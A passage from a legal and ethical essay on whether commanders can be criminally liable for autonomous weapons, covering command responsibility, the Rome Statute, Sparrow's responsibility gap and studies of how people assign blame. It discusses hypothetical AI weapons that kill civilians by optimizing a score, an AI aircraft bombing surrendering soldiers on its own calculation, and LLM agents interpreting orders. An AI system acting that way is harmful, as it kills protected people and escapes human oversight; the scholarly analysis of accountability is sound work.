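A superior must punish crimes as well as prevent them, and a weapon cannot be punished in any ordinary sense. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which the Bemba trial judges read broadly to include restraining or holding back. A commander could repress a weapon's crimes by having programmers correct the fault or by taking the weapon out of service.

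Spadaro argues that reprogramming a weapon is not an adequate punishment, because it doesn't deter the weapon or give it what it deserves. American courts can convict a corporation, fine it or close its business, but people feel the consequences. Command responsibility also requires commanders to discipline subordinates or refer them to prosecutors, and a commander can't do either with a weapon. Since effective control means the material ability to carry out a superior's duties, she concludes that the commander lacks it.

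That conclusion goes too far, because the tribunals define effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish. Suppose a commander knows that one of his soldiers is about to blow himself up in a market, and does nothing. Nobody can punish the soldier afterwards, but the commander could have stopped him. The impossibility of punishment therefore rules out a charge of failing to punish, but does not by itself rule out a charge of failing to prevent.

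Punishment also helps prevent further offences. In Strugar's case, the appeal judges worried that unpunished soldiers would take their commander's silence as approval and offend again. A weapon does not interpret silence as approval, but if its settings stay the same, it will wreck another bus whenever the same conditions arise. The commander therefore has at least as much reason to correct a weapon as to discipline a soldier. However, this does not make the weapon a subordinate, because scrapping a faulty truck also prevents further harm.

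### The underlying crime

The greatest obstacle to treating a weapon as a subordinate is that a superior is liable only for subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends it. If neither the weapon nor any person intended to attack civilians, the attack that the commander failed to prevent was not a crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias consider two ways round this. One is to find the mental element in the weapon itself. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. They argue that a weapon can detect circumstances and that its code can make it certain that a target will be destroyed. Zamani reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has similarly proposed that patterns in a system's code might amount to an "algorithmic mens rea" (guilty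 mind).

Even under this generous definition, the weapon at the bridge would not count as knowing the fact that makes the attack a crime. Its calculations predicted that the bus would be wrecked but did not represent the passengers as civilians. A weapon whose software labelled the bus "civilian" and then ignored the label would count as knowing it. An army could therefore protect its commanders from liability by buying weapons that recognize less.

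Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to drop the mental element. On this view, the outward act of targeting civilians is wrong in itself, and a court needs to ask about a guilty mind only if it wants to blame the one who acted. They support this with several features of the existing law:

- A prosecutor need not identify the soldier who committed the crime, so he cannot prove that soldier's state of mind.
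- A commander must step in before a crime is complete.
- Courts have applied the doctrine to crimes that remained unfinished.
- A commander's own offence is neglect of duty, so he does not share his subordinates' guilt.

None of these makes the mental element unnecessary. A court that cannot name the killer can still infer intent from the facts, for example if soldiers of a known unit shot bound prisoners at close range. A duty to act early does not make a commander criminally liable if no crime follows. Unfinished crimes even support requiring a mental element, since a failed attempt may do no outward harm and is criminal because of the intent behind it.

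The argument from neglect of duty draws on a disagreement among lawyers about what a commander is guilty of. In the *Halilović* case, which Buchan and Tsagourias quote, ICTY trial judges held that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, not as though he had committed the crime himself. According to a commentary that Spadaro cites, most scholars and judges take the opposite view. But the *Halilović* judges still based the commander's responsibility on "the crimes committed by his subordinates" and measured it by the gravity of those crimes, so even on their reading there has to be a crime.

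The proposal looks worse when applied to people. Suppose the lieutenant takes every reasonable precaution but still mistakes the bus for a troop carrier in the dark and fires on it. Civilians die, but he has not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking them. If the outward act were enough, his commander could be guilty of failing to prevent a crime that the lieutenant did not commit. A court could avoid this only by requiring the mental element for soldiers but not for machines, and the Rome Statute does not provide for two versions of the rule.

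### Subordinates who have an excuse

Buchan and Tsagourias have a better argument, based on soldiers who do wrong but are not to blame. Criminal lawyers distinguish between a justification, which makes an act lawful, and an excuse, which leaves it unlawful but clears the person who did it. Killing an attacker in self-defence is justified, while a person with a severe mental illness may be excused. The legal scholar Chantal Meloni argues that a superior is not liable for acts that were justified but can be liable for failing to prevent acts that were merely excused. Buchan and Tsagourias reason that if a superior can be held responsible for a subordinate who is excused, he can also be held responsible for a machine.

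Spadaro replies that human subordinates are excused only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. This is true, but the rarity of excuses alone doesn't justify treating machines differently, because a law that holds a commander liable for one blameless subordinate could also hold him liable for many.

A better reply distinguishes blame from intent. If another officer forces a soldier at gunpoint to shoot a prisoner, the soldier may have an excuse, but he knows that the man is a prisoner and means to shoot him. All the elements of the crime are present even if the soldier is not to blame. The weapon at the bridge lacks intent as well as blame, so the coerced soldier's case doesn't support treating its attack as a crime.

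A closer parallel is a mentally ill soldier who hallucinates and believes that the bus is a tank. Like the weapon, he lacks the intent to attack civilians. Many people would still want to punish a commander who knew of the hallucinations and left him at his post with a rocket launcher. But the commander's own decision to use him explains that reaction, and a prosecutor could base a case on that decision without pretending that the soldier committed a crime.

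The law on child soldiers takes a similar approach. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof 2018) explains that a young child may be unable to understand his acts well enough to commit a war crime. Recruiting or using children under fifteen is itself a war crime, so courts can hold the adult in charge liable without stretching command responsibility. The chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone said he would not indict people for what they had done as children, and would pursue their recruiters and commanders instead. No comparable ban exists for autonomous weapons, and Crootof thinks one is unlikely.

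The argument from excuses therefore fails for a machine that has no intent. It shows that a superior can be guilty when his subordinate is not to blame, but Buchan and Tsagourias need to show that he can be guilty even when the subordinate has no intent.

### Proposals to change the doctrine

Some lawyers accept that the present law does not fit and would change it. According to Spadaro, Peter Margulies and Neha Jain would change the doctrine to cover some forms of machine wrongdoing. Crootof lists related ideas, including Jens David Ohlin's proposal for a graduated scheme of criminal liability for commanders whose autonomous weapons commit war crimes. She also lists "procurement responsibility", which would fall on the official who acquired the weapon. Geoffrey Corn suggested it, though his account of responsible command concerned human soldiers.

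In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt the doctrine themselves by recognizing AI systems as "digital subordinates". The paper focuses mainly on software that recommends targets to people, such as Lavender and Gospel, which Israel's armed forces used in Gaza. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders of such a system.

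This would widen the range of possible defendants far beyond what Buchan and Tsagourias defend. A procurement officer who signed a contract three years earlier cannot recall the software or stop a strike, so he has no effective control over the software. Human officers approve the targets such software recommends, and those officers are already subordinates in the ordinary sense. Scharf and Bazzy have good reason to doubt that approval always involves real judgment, since people under time pressure tend to accept what a machine suggests. But if an officer approves a target without knowing it is a shelter, calling the software a subordinate does not supply the missing intent.

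Judges would also face a problem of legality, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A prosecutor could answer that command responsibility is a form of liability and not a crime, but a defendant would have a serious argument that only states can extend it to weapons. Spadaro writes that states could do so by amending the Statute, concluding a new treaty, or revising their military manuals and codes until customary law changed. She doubts that any of this is necessary or useful.

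She and Crootof both fear that a reformed doctrine would punish people who are not guilty. It would make the person nominally in control liable for what he neither intended nor foresaw, and so bring criminal negligence into international law. Crootof considers it unjust to convict commanders for acts of a weapon "that they can neither predict nor punish".

Their objection needs refining, because the doctrine already contains something close to negligence. ICC judges read "should have known" that way in 2009, and Crootof herself compares the tribunals' standard to gross negligence. A reform would add liability for negligence when nobody has committed an underlying crime. When a careless commander fails to stop a murderer, at least one person has chosen to commit a war crime. If nobody has made that choice, convicting the commander would treat an accident as a war crime. The objection is also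 weaker after a first incident. The commander at the bridge learns at 02:00 what the weapon may do next, so its second attack is no longer unpredictable.

James Kraska avoids this difficulty by looking beyond criminal law. He argues that AI weapons leave no accountability gap, because a commander answers to his military and civilian superiors for every weapon and tactic he uses. Kraska calls this command accountability, and it includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal punishment. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly favors administrative inquiries and sanctions, which do not require proof of criminal intent and can lead to reforms of the whole organization. Australia's decision to withdraw awards from officers after the killings in Afghanistan was one such sanction. Dickinson concedes that these measures depend on an army's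 willingness to use them against its own officers. They also do not settle whether a commander is criminally liable.

Matthew Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer, has proposed using command responsibility as a standard for designing weapons. He argued in a 2021 article that a commander must be able to understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate its unexpected actions. His proposal uses the doctrine's duties without treating the weapon as a subordinate, so it does not require the weapon to have committed a crime. It leaves open who is guilty when an army buys a weapon that fails the standard.

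### Crootof's warning about analogies

The choice of comparison can decide a legal question in advance. Crootof's example is the rule that fighters must distinguish civilians from lawful targets. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, its use is lawful as long as people can direct it at lawful targets. If it is like a soldier, it has to make the distinction itself, and in 2018 she thought no such weapon could. Campaigners on both sides switch between the comparisons as it suits them. For example, those who want a ban describe a robot soldier that cannot obey the law, then point out that states have banned other weapons.

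Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can act more independently than a gun but less independently than a soldier, so neither comparison fits. A soldier arrives for training with common sense and a basic morality, whereas the weapon has only its code and data. Picturing a single robot is also misleading, because an autonomous weapon may be a piece of software or a network of sensors and machines.

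She thinks animals are in many ways the closest match. They act independently and respond to training, but they cannot learn the law of war or form criminal intent. In the Second World War, Soviet soldiers trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but used Soviet tanks for practice. The Soviet tanks ran on diesel and the German ones on gasoline, so on the battlefield the dogs ran towards the Soviet tanks, which smelled familiar. Like the weapon at the bridge, the dogs had learned something other than what their trainers intended.

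Medieval courts punished animals themselves, imprisoning one dog for a year and condemning several pigs to death for killing infants. Modern law has abandoned such trials, but it has almost no rules on who is responsible when an animal causes what looks like a war crime. So although animals are the best comparison for autonomous weapons, the comparison provides little legal guidance. Crootof concludes that states need new rules, and would make the state strictly liable for the harm its autonomous weapons do.

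Her warning allows some comparisons, but anyone who makes one must show that the two cases are alike in the respect that the legal rule depends on. For command responsibility, that respect is the capacity to commit a crime. A weapon may resemble a soldier in its place in the battle plan, its freedom to choose methods and its commander's power to recall it, and still lack that capacity.

### Failing to supervise the people around the weapon

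Command responsibility still applies to the people who build, program and operate the weapon. Spadaro accepts that their superior is liable if one of them uses the weapon to commit a war crime and the superior culpably fails to prevent or punish it. The relationship between two people, the underlying crime and the possibility of punishment are all present in that case.

The case is easiest to make against an operator's superior. He has to make sure the operator knows how the weapon works, how it may fail and how to switch it off. He can also limit where and when the operator uses it, and he needs reports on its attacks. When a weapon first malfunctions and kills civilians, the operator may have committed no crime, in which case his superior is not liable either. But both now know about the malfunction, and if the operator keeps using the weapon with the state of mind the crime requires, a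 superior who knew or should have known this and did not stop him can be guilty. Spadaro thinks the superior may have to order the weapon out of service until programmers have corrected it.

Programmers and developers are harder to hold liable. They may have done their work in peacetime, before the law of war applied, and far from any battlefield. Before charging their supervisor, a prosecutor would have to connect their work to the armed conflict, show that it caused the attack and prove that they had the necessary intent. A programmer who knowingly writes software to attack ambulances could meet these conditions, but one who forgets to include buses in a list of protected vehicles would not.

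Suppose a sergeant operates the weapon at the bridge and can switch it off, and the commander supervises him. At 02:00 both see the wreck of the first bus. An observer then radios that three more buses are on the way and that the weapon's software has already selected one of them. If the sergeant deliberately lets the attack proceed, a prosecutor can argue that he has committed a war crime. The commander, who heard the same message and gave no order, would be liable for failing to prevent the crime.

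Without the radio message, the sergeant may regard a second bus as possible but unlikely. For most crimes, ICC judges have required virtual certainty about future consequences, so his state of mind would not be enough at the ICC. If he commits no crime, command responsibility does not apply to the commander, even though both men had two hours to act.

If the message reaches only the commander and he keeps it to himself, the sergeant is innocent because he doesn't know about it, and the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent. Command responsibility then doesn't apply to the commander, even though he knows as much as he did when both men heard the message. A prosecutor would have to charge him with carrying out the attack himself, using the weapon and the sergeant to do it.

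## What changes when the one who carries out the order has no judgment

A court can convict the lieutenant at the bridge because he had judgment and ignored it. His judgment also protects his commander, which is easy to overlook until a weapon replaces him. He can refuse a criminal order or correct a careless one, and he himself answers for any crime he commits on his own initiative. His training and conscience give the commander reason to trust him to choose the means.

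### The duty to refuse

German law forbids a soldier to carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who obeys anyway is guilty only if he recognized that the act was a crime or if that was obvious from what he knew. The jury in William Calley's trial over My Lai applied a similar rule. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obedience excuses a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

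An Israeli military court gave the best-known explanation of what makes an order manifestly unlawful. On 29 October 1956, border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers who were returning to Kafr Qasim from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. Major Shmuel Malinki, the battalion commander, had ordered his officers to shoot anyone outdoors during the curfew. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag, and the court convicted Malinki and several of his subordinates. Some officers who had received the same order in nearby villages let latecomers go home, which saved lives and kept Malinki from having to answer for more deaths.

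A commander cannot count on such refusals. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, told participants to relay orders to give another person mildly painful electric shocks. In one study 10 of 40 participants, and in another 10 of 48, refused to relay some of the orders. They were civilians who faced no punishment for refusing. Officer cadets may find refusing harder. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that cadets who disobeyed had a weaker sense of agency than civilians did, even when disobeying spared someone pain.

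Engineers can also build a weapon with limits that block certain attacks. These limits may be more dependable than a frightened soldier in the cases they cover, but someone has to think of those cases beforehand. The officers near Kafr Qasim did not need a preset rule to spare farm workers who had not heard of a curfew.

### Careless orders and reasons for trust

The commander at the bridge did not mention civilian vehicles. A conscientious lieutenant would have supplied the missing limit himself or radioed to ask. An officer can keep an order brief by leaving out what everyone in his unit knows. Leaving the same thing out of a weapon's settings is more serious, because nothing later in the process will put it back.

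A subordinate's guilt does not always reduce his commander's. At Kafr Qasim, the court punished both the major who gave the order and men who carried it out. The subordinate's guilt helps the commander most when nobody ordered the crime, as at the bridge.

A commander can also draw wider conclusions from a soldier's record than from a weapon's. A soldier who has treated prisoners well will probably be careful with a bus, because the same respect for the law and human life guides him in both situations. A weapon that spared buses at three crossings may have done so only because wrecking them would not have improved its score. That record offers little reassurance about a fourth crossing, where the road is narrower and blocking it with a wreck could improve the score.

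### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A commander may have good reason to rely on a weapon that then kills people unlawfully. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that in some such cases nobody is to blame. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out his argument and tested how ordinary people react to his example.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It may, for instance, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who else could answer for the attack:

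- The programmers: they built a weapon that learns from experience, so they do not control what it later does. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for their children's actions once the children have left their care.
- The commanding officer: he sent the aircraft, but he did not choose this target and could not fully control the choice.
- The aircraft: it made the choice, but Sparrow thinks that only something capable of being punished can be responsible, and a machine cannot suffer.

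Sparrow concludes that there is a responsibility gap, where nobody can justly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. He also thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for the killing, so he would prohibit such weapons.

The argument rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they sufficiently control. Kneer and Christen illustrate it with a driver whose car loses a wheel. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure.

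Sparrow's comparison with parents is weak. Parents stop answering for a grown child because the child has become a responsible person, and the aircraft never does. Sparrow treats the aircraft as independent enough to relieve the people behind it of responsibility, even though it cannot bear any itself. He can still argue that the commander could not predict the attack, but that excuses the commander only if it was reasonable to use such an unpredictable weapon. Similarly, the driver would be to blame for the lost wheel if she had never had the car checked.

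The weapon at the bridge is an easier case than Sparrow's aircraft because it optimized a score that people had given it and did not form its own aims. A trial run with a civilian bus might have revealed the problem. There would be a responsibility gap for the first bus only if the commander and everyone who built, tested and approved the weapon had taken reasonable care.

That could happen, but it can happen with soldiers too, as when a careful lieutenant mistakes the bus for a troop carrier. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, says he answers the worry about accountability gaps by comparing autonomous weapons' mistakes with human ones.

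Heller's comparison works best for isolated errors. A soldier who misjudges a shape in the dark may not do so again, but every copy of a weapon with the same settings can repeat the same mistaken attack.

### The weapon as a tool

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, regards an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool and divides the responsibility for its use among people. Sparrow holds that nobody else is responsible for what an agent does for its own ends. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. On this view, responsibility for killing in war is always shared between soldiers and those who direct them.

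Schieman borrows a distinction from the political scientist Heather Roff. Autonomy can mean giving laws to oneself, which machines cannot do, or having the authority to carry out a task. A weapon has that authority only because people delegated it, and those people are responsible for judging whether the weapon is fit for the task.

Schieman's main example involves human soldiers. In March 2006, Private Steven Green and other American soldiers left their checkpoint in Iraq, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted Green despite a criminal record. He had said four times in an interview with a combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had expressed similar wishes to his battalion commander. His superiors kept him on duty. Schieman thinks they share the blame because they had overwhelming evidence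 that Green could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. He also thinks their share of the blame does not make Green any less guilty.

The example shows that a commander can be at fault for relying on someone unfit for the task. But Green's superiors had clear warnings, and Sparrow's argument concerns a weapon that gives none. Schieman partly answers this by arguing that, because war is so grave, a commander's competence matters morally, as well as his knowledge and intentions. That is a plausible moral standard, but a criminal conviction usually requires more than incompetence.

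Schieman also thinks that existing "smart" weapons offer a reasonable precedent, but concedes that newer ones will require more foresight and competence. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, doubt that the precedent is enough. They expect AI weapons to challenge commanders in ways that earlier smart systems did not, and think the theory of command responsibility will have to change. The two views are compatible on the weapon's moral status, because a weapon can still be a tool even if it is much harder to control than earlier ones.

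### Whether all the blame returns to the commander

Even if the weapon is a tool, the commander does not necessarily bear the lieutenant's share of the blame as well as his own, because blame is not a fixed amount that the people involved divide among themselves. A saboteur who kills passengers by cutting a train's brakes is guilty of murder. If the brakes fail because an engineer skipped an inspection, the engineer is guilty of negligence rather than murder, even if the same number of people die and there is no saboteur to blame.

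In an article on command responsibility for military AI, Oimann and Salatino (2025) distinguish responsibility for the outcome of a machine's actions from responsibility for deciding to use the machine. A commander is responsible for the decision, but in their view cannot take on all the responsibility for the outcome, so some of the responsibility that a human subordinate would have borne remains unassigned. They also report an objection by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who see no reason to compare the blame in the actual case with the blame there would have been if a person had acted.

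The objection is convincing. The lieutenant deserves severe blame because he knew about the passengers and killed them anyway. When the weapon destroys the bus, nobody has chosen to kill people they knew were there, so there is no reason to look for someone to blame as severely.

People do have to take over the lieutenant's work of considering which vehicles use the road, what the order leaves out and when the weapon should hold its fire. A commander with a lieutenant could reasonably leave these questions until they arose, but with the weapon, he or someone else has to settle them before it is switched on. Anyone who neglects his part is to blame for that neglect.

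Designers, testers and the officials who approve the weapon can share this work with the commander. Sharing it can make blame harder to divide, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. It was hard to work out how much blame each person deserved, but that did not mean nobody deserved any. An investigation into the bus might face the same difficulty, and it would be a mistake to treat a complicated answer as a responsibility gap.

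### When the weapon interprets its orders

The weapon at the bridge has no judgment, but it is less certain that the same is true of newer systems. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines AI agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans steps towards it, uses other software or equipment to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. The paper deals mainly with agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations, not with weapons that fire. It is unclear how far armed forces have got with these agents, though the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

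Davidovic argues that these agents take over two things that used to belong to people:

- Initiative: the agent decides when to gather more evidence and when to consult a human. If shade from trees once altered a vehicle's color, the agent may remember this and proceed with less certainty next time, or send another sensor to check.
- Interpretation: the agent works out what an instruction requires. Told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it sets its own intermediate goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. Even a rule about when to consult a human means only what the language model takes it to mean.

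Davidovic argues that human control is meaningful only if human judgment is part of the explanation of what happened. She does not think an officer's final approval is enough, and compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left a video-supported alibi out of the evidence. The missing alibi explains the charge better than the prosecutor's signature does. She also does not think people can supervise such agents in real time, because they would need another AI tool that would also have to interpret. She concludes that armies cannot justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations under present and foreseeable conditions.

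Her argument may count equally against ordinary command. Commanders have long decided from what their staff chose to show them, and their judgment has often been several steps away from the outcome. People accept this partly because staff officers can recognize what matters and can answer for leaving it out. In Davidovic's example, the police officer is plainly at fault. If an AI agent had compiled the file, nobody would be at fault in his place, unless someone had been careless in building or relying on the agent. The difficulty lies more in moving judgment to something that cannot answer for it than in moving it away from the commander.

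Whether an agent's interpretation counts as judgment depends on the legal purpose of the question. Suppose such an agent receives the bridge order in the commander's own words. It may well infer that it should not fire on civilian vehicles, since an officer who gives such an order normally means that. If it holds its fire, it has corrected a careless order as a good lieutenant would, and the passengers survive whether or not the agent understands anything.

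Davidovic quotes guidance from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain that sets a higher standard. The guidance describes human moral agency as the capacity to judge right and wrong "while retaining responsibility for the actions and choices pursued". An artificial agent may imitate judgment, but it cannot retain responsibility, since punishment would mean nothing to it.

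A commander therefore cannot clear himself by saying that the agent decided to attack the bus, because the excess-of-orders defence depends on the decision of another person who can answer for it. But he could tell the court that the agent had spared civilian vehicles in hundreds of realistic tests, because this bears on what he had reason to expect. For that purpose, the agent must have been reliable, but it need not have understood why civilians should be spared.

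Such evidence is weaker when an agent can remember and reinterpret. Davidovic notes that the agent may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer, because of something it recorded earlier. The simple weapon at the bridge will treat the same inputs the same way unless its settings change. A commander who uses an agent gains some protection against careless wording but has less assurance that it will behave tomorrow night as it did tonight.

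### How people assign blame

Kneer and Christen tested reactions to Sparrow's example in an online experiment with 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but its pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants were told that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated the responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

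The table shows the size of the differences between the two versions, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 is usually called medium and one of 0.8 large.

| Comparison | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more morally responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more morally responsible the general was when he sent the AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
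| Difference in the average for pilot and general together (not statistically significant) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

In all three countries, people blamed the general more when he had sent a machine. The difference in Japan was significant and about as large as in Germany, although Oimann and Salatino report that Japanese participants held him equally responsible in both versions.

The average for the pilot and general together hardly changed, as if participants treated blame as a fixed amount and moved only some of it from the pilot to the general. They held the general less responsible for the machine's attack than they held a human pilot for his own. They also rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average.

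These results come from one short story, and its wording may have encouraged people to blame the machine. The story also omitted facts a court would most want to know, such as whether the general had tested the aircraft or received warnings. The published version of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recommends having the same people judge both versions of the story, which tends to reduce bias.

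Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not establish who deserves the blame. If average ratings determined moral responsibility, the AI pilot would be morally responsible, which almost no philosopher accepts. Oimann and Salatino also distinguish how people assign responsibility from how they should. They point out that the controversy over General Yamashita's conviction concerned his knowledge of the crimes and his control over his troops, not whether the public blamed him or he blamed himself.

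The findings are more useful as a warning about how juries and the public may react. People may blame a commander too much because they want someone to answer for the deaths, or too little because the machine seems to have decided. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. That result seems to be the opposite of their own finding about the general, so it would be unwise to predict a verdict from either.

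### How responsible commanders feel

A commander who feels responsible is more likely to check what he has set in motion. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon security studies institute in Hawaii, warns that AI can become "a kind of moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorized rather than as their own act. Experiments on people who give orders provide some evidence about this risk.

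In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key to give the victim a painful electric shock and earn five cents. The researchers asked participants how responsible they felt. They also asked participants to estimate the time between the key press and the tone that followed, because people tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they have a strong sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action.

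In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 35 women, agents who chose freely estimated the interval at 437 milliseconds on average, and agents under orders at 487. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477) or merely watched an agent choose (475). By this measure, commanders did not gain the sense of agency that agents lost under orders. When asked directly, though, commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5 percent. They may have reported what they thought they ought to feel, or the time estimates may measure something other than responsibility.

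The second experiment, with 31 women, comes closer to a mission-type order, because it varied how much the commander's instruction determined what happened:

| What happened to the commander's instruction | How responsible commanders felt |
|---|---|
| The agent had to carry it out | 90 percent |
| A computer randomly passed on either the instruction or its opposite | 64 percent |
| The agent was free to refuse it | 42 percent |

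Commanders in the experiment felt least responsible for a shock when another person could decide whether to give it, even less than when chance decided. This suggests that a commander might feel more responsible for an unpredictable weapon than for a lieutenant with discretion. But the payment also changed when the agent was free to refuse. Only the agent then earned money from a shock, which may also have lowered the commanders' ratings.

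In their 2022 studies, Caspar and colleagues compared commanding a person with commanding a robot. In the first study, participants felt about equally responsible for the human (81 percent) and the robot (82 percent). In the second, they felt more responsible for the robot (86 percent) than for the human (76 percent). They ordered almost the same number of shocks through the robot as through the person.

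These results do not support the fear that machines make commanders feel less responsible, but they do not rule out that effect for optimizing weapons. The robot only pressed the button the participant had selected. A commander whose weapon chooses the target and the method may feel more like the participants whose agents could refuse.

Such feelings do not change the commander's duty to the people on the road. Feeling 42 percent responsible does not make him 42 percent guilty, and he may be entirely at fault even if he feels no responsibility. But if delegation does weaken the feeling of responsibility, an army should not rely on a commander's conscience to make him check the weapon's settings.

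## Judging the commander as the user of a weapon

If the weapon at the bridge is an instrument, destroying the bus was the commander's own attack, and a court can convict him even if nobody else committed a crime. But the prosecutor then has to prove more about the commander's state of mind. Under command responsibility, it could be enough that he should have known what would happen and did too little about it. To convict him as the attacker at the International Criminal Court (ICC), the prosecutor must prove that he meant to attack civilians or knew that it would happen.

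### Committing the crime himself

Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime as an individual, jointly with another, or through another person. Acting as an individual is called direct perpetration, and the usual example is a soldier who pulls the trigger. It can also cover someone whose weapon takes effect later. A man who buries a mine on a footpath kills the villager who steps on it, even if the man is asleep when it explodes.

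The commander approved the settings that determined what the weapon did. DKI APCSS notes that nobody has ever required a rifle or a missile to have intentions, because its users supply them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues similarly that the rule against attacking civilians governs how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves.

A mine, however, does not select its victims. In *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps*, the legal scholar Marta Bo reports that Paola Gaeta thinks it unclear whether an attack caused by an autonomous system's failure counts as its user's act. That doubt is reasonable when a weapon malfunctions, but weaker at the bridge, where the weapon followed its settings. A court could treat switching the weapon on as the commander's act and ask separately what he expected to follow. Otherwise an army could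 put its attacks beyond the criminal law by giving its weapons more autonomy.

The commander might also say that he directed the attack at enemy vehicles. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that neither the Rome Statute nor Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, defines a separate war crime of attacking without distinguishing soldiers from civilians. The prosecutor therefore has to show that civilians were the object of the commander's attack. That depends mostly on what the commander knew about how the weapon would treat a civilian bus.

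### Acting through another person

Under the common law, lawyers call a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an innocent agent, and treat the crime as the work of the person who used them. In 1840 English judges upheld the murder conviction of Catherine Michael, who wanted her baby dead. She gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Neither the nurse nor the boy knew what was in the bottle.

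The Rome Statute goes further by providing that a person can commit a crime through another "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". ICC judges have applied this rule to leaders of armed groups, drawing on the German scholar Claus Roxin's theory that a leader can control a crime through an organization whose members obey almost automatically and are easy to replace. The theory fits mission command poorly, since a subordinate who picks his own means does not obey automatically. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the trial judges did not find that his militia worked this way, and in 2014 they convicted him as an accessory instead.

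Neither rule fits a machine. The Statute requires another *person*, and its ban on extending crimes by analogy gives a defendant a good argument against reading the word more widely. The common-law rule is unnecessary for a weapon. Judges developed it because another person's act might otherwise have broken the causal link between the poisoner and the death, and the law already compares an innocent agent to things like weapons. For example, a prosecutor doesn't have to call a dog an agent to charge the man who set it on a neighbour.

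The poison reached the baby in a way Michael had not planned, but she had wanted the baby to die. Innocent agency connected her to the act, and her own intention made it murder. A prosecutor who proved that the commander had acted through the weapon would likewise still have to prove what he intended or knew.

Both rules can apply to the people around the weapon. Suppose the commander sets it to attack buses but tells a sergeant that it will engage only tanks, and the sergeant switches it on. The sergeant is innocent and is a person, so the commander has committed the crime through him.

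### Article 30 and the Lubanga judgment

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental element for most crimes at the ICC. It requires knowledge of the relevant circumstances and consequences, and also intent, which it defines separately for conduct and consequences:

- A person intends his conduct if he means to engage in it.
- He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

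A commander who wants the passengers dead meets this test no matter how unlikely a bus is to come. The commander at the bridge did not want them dead, so the case depends on the words "will occur".

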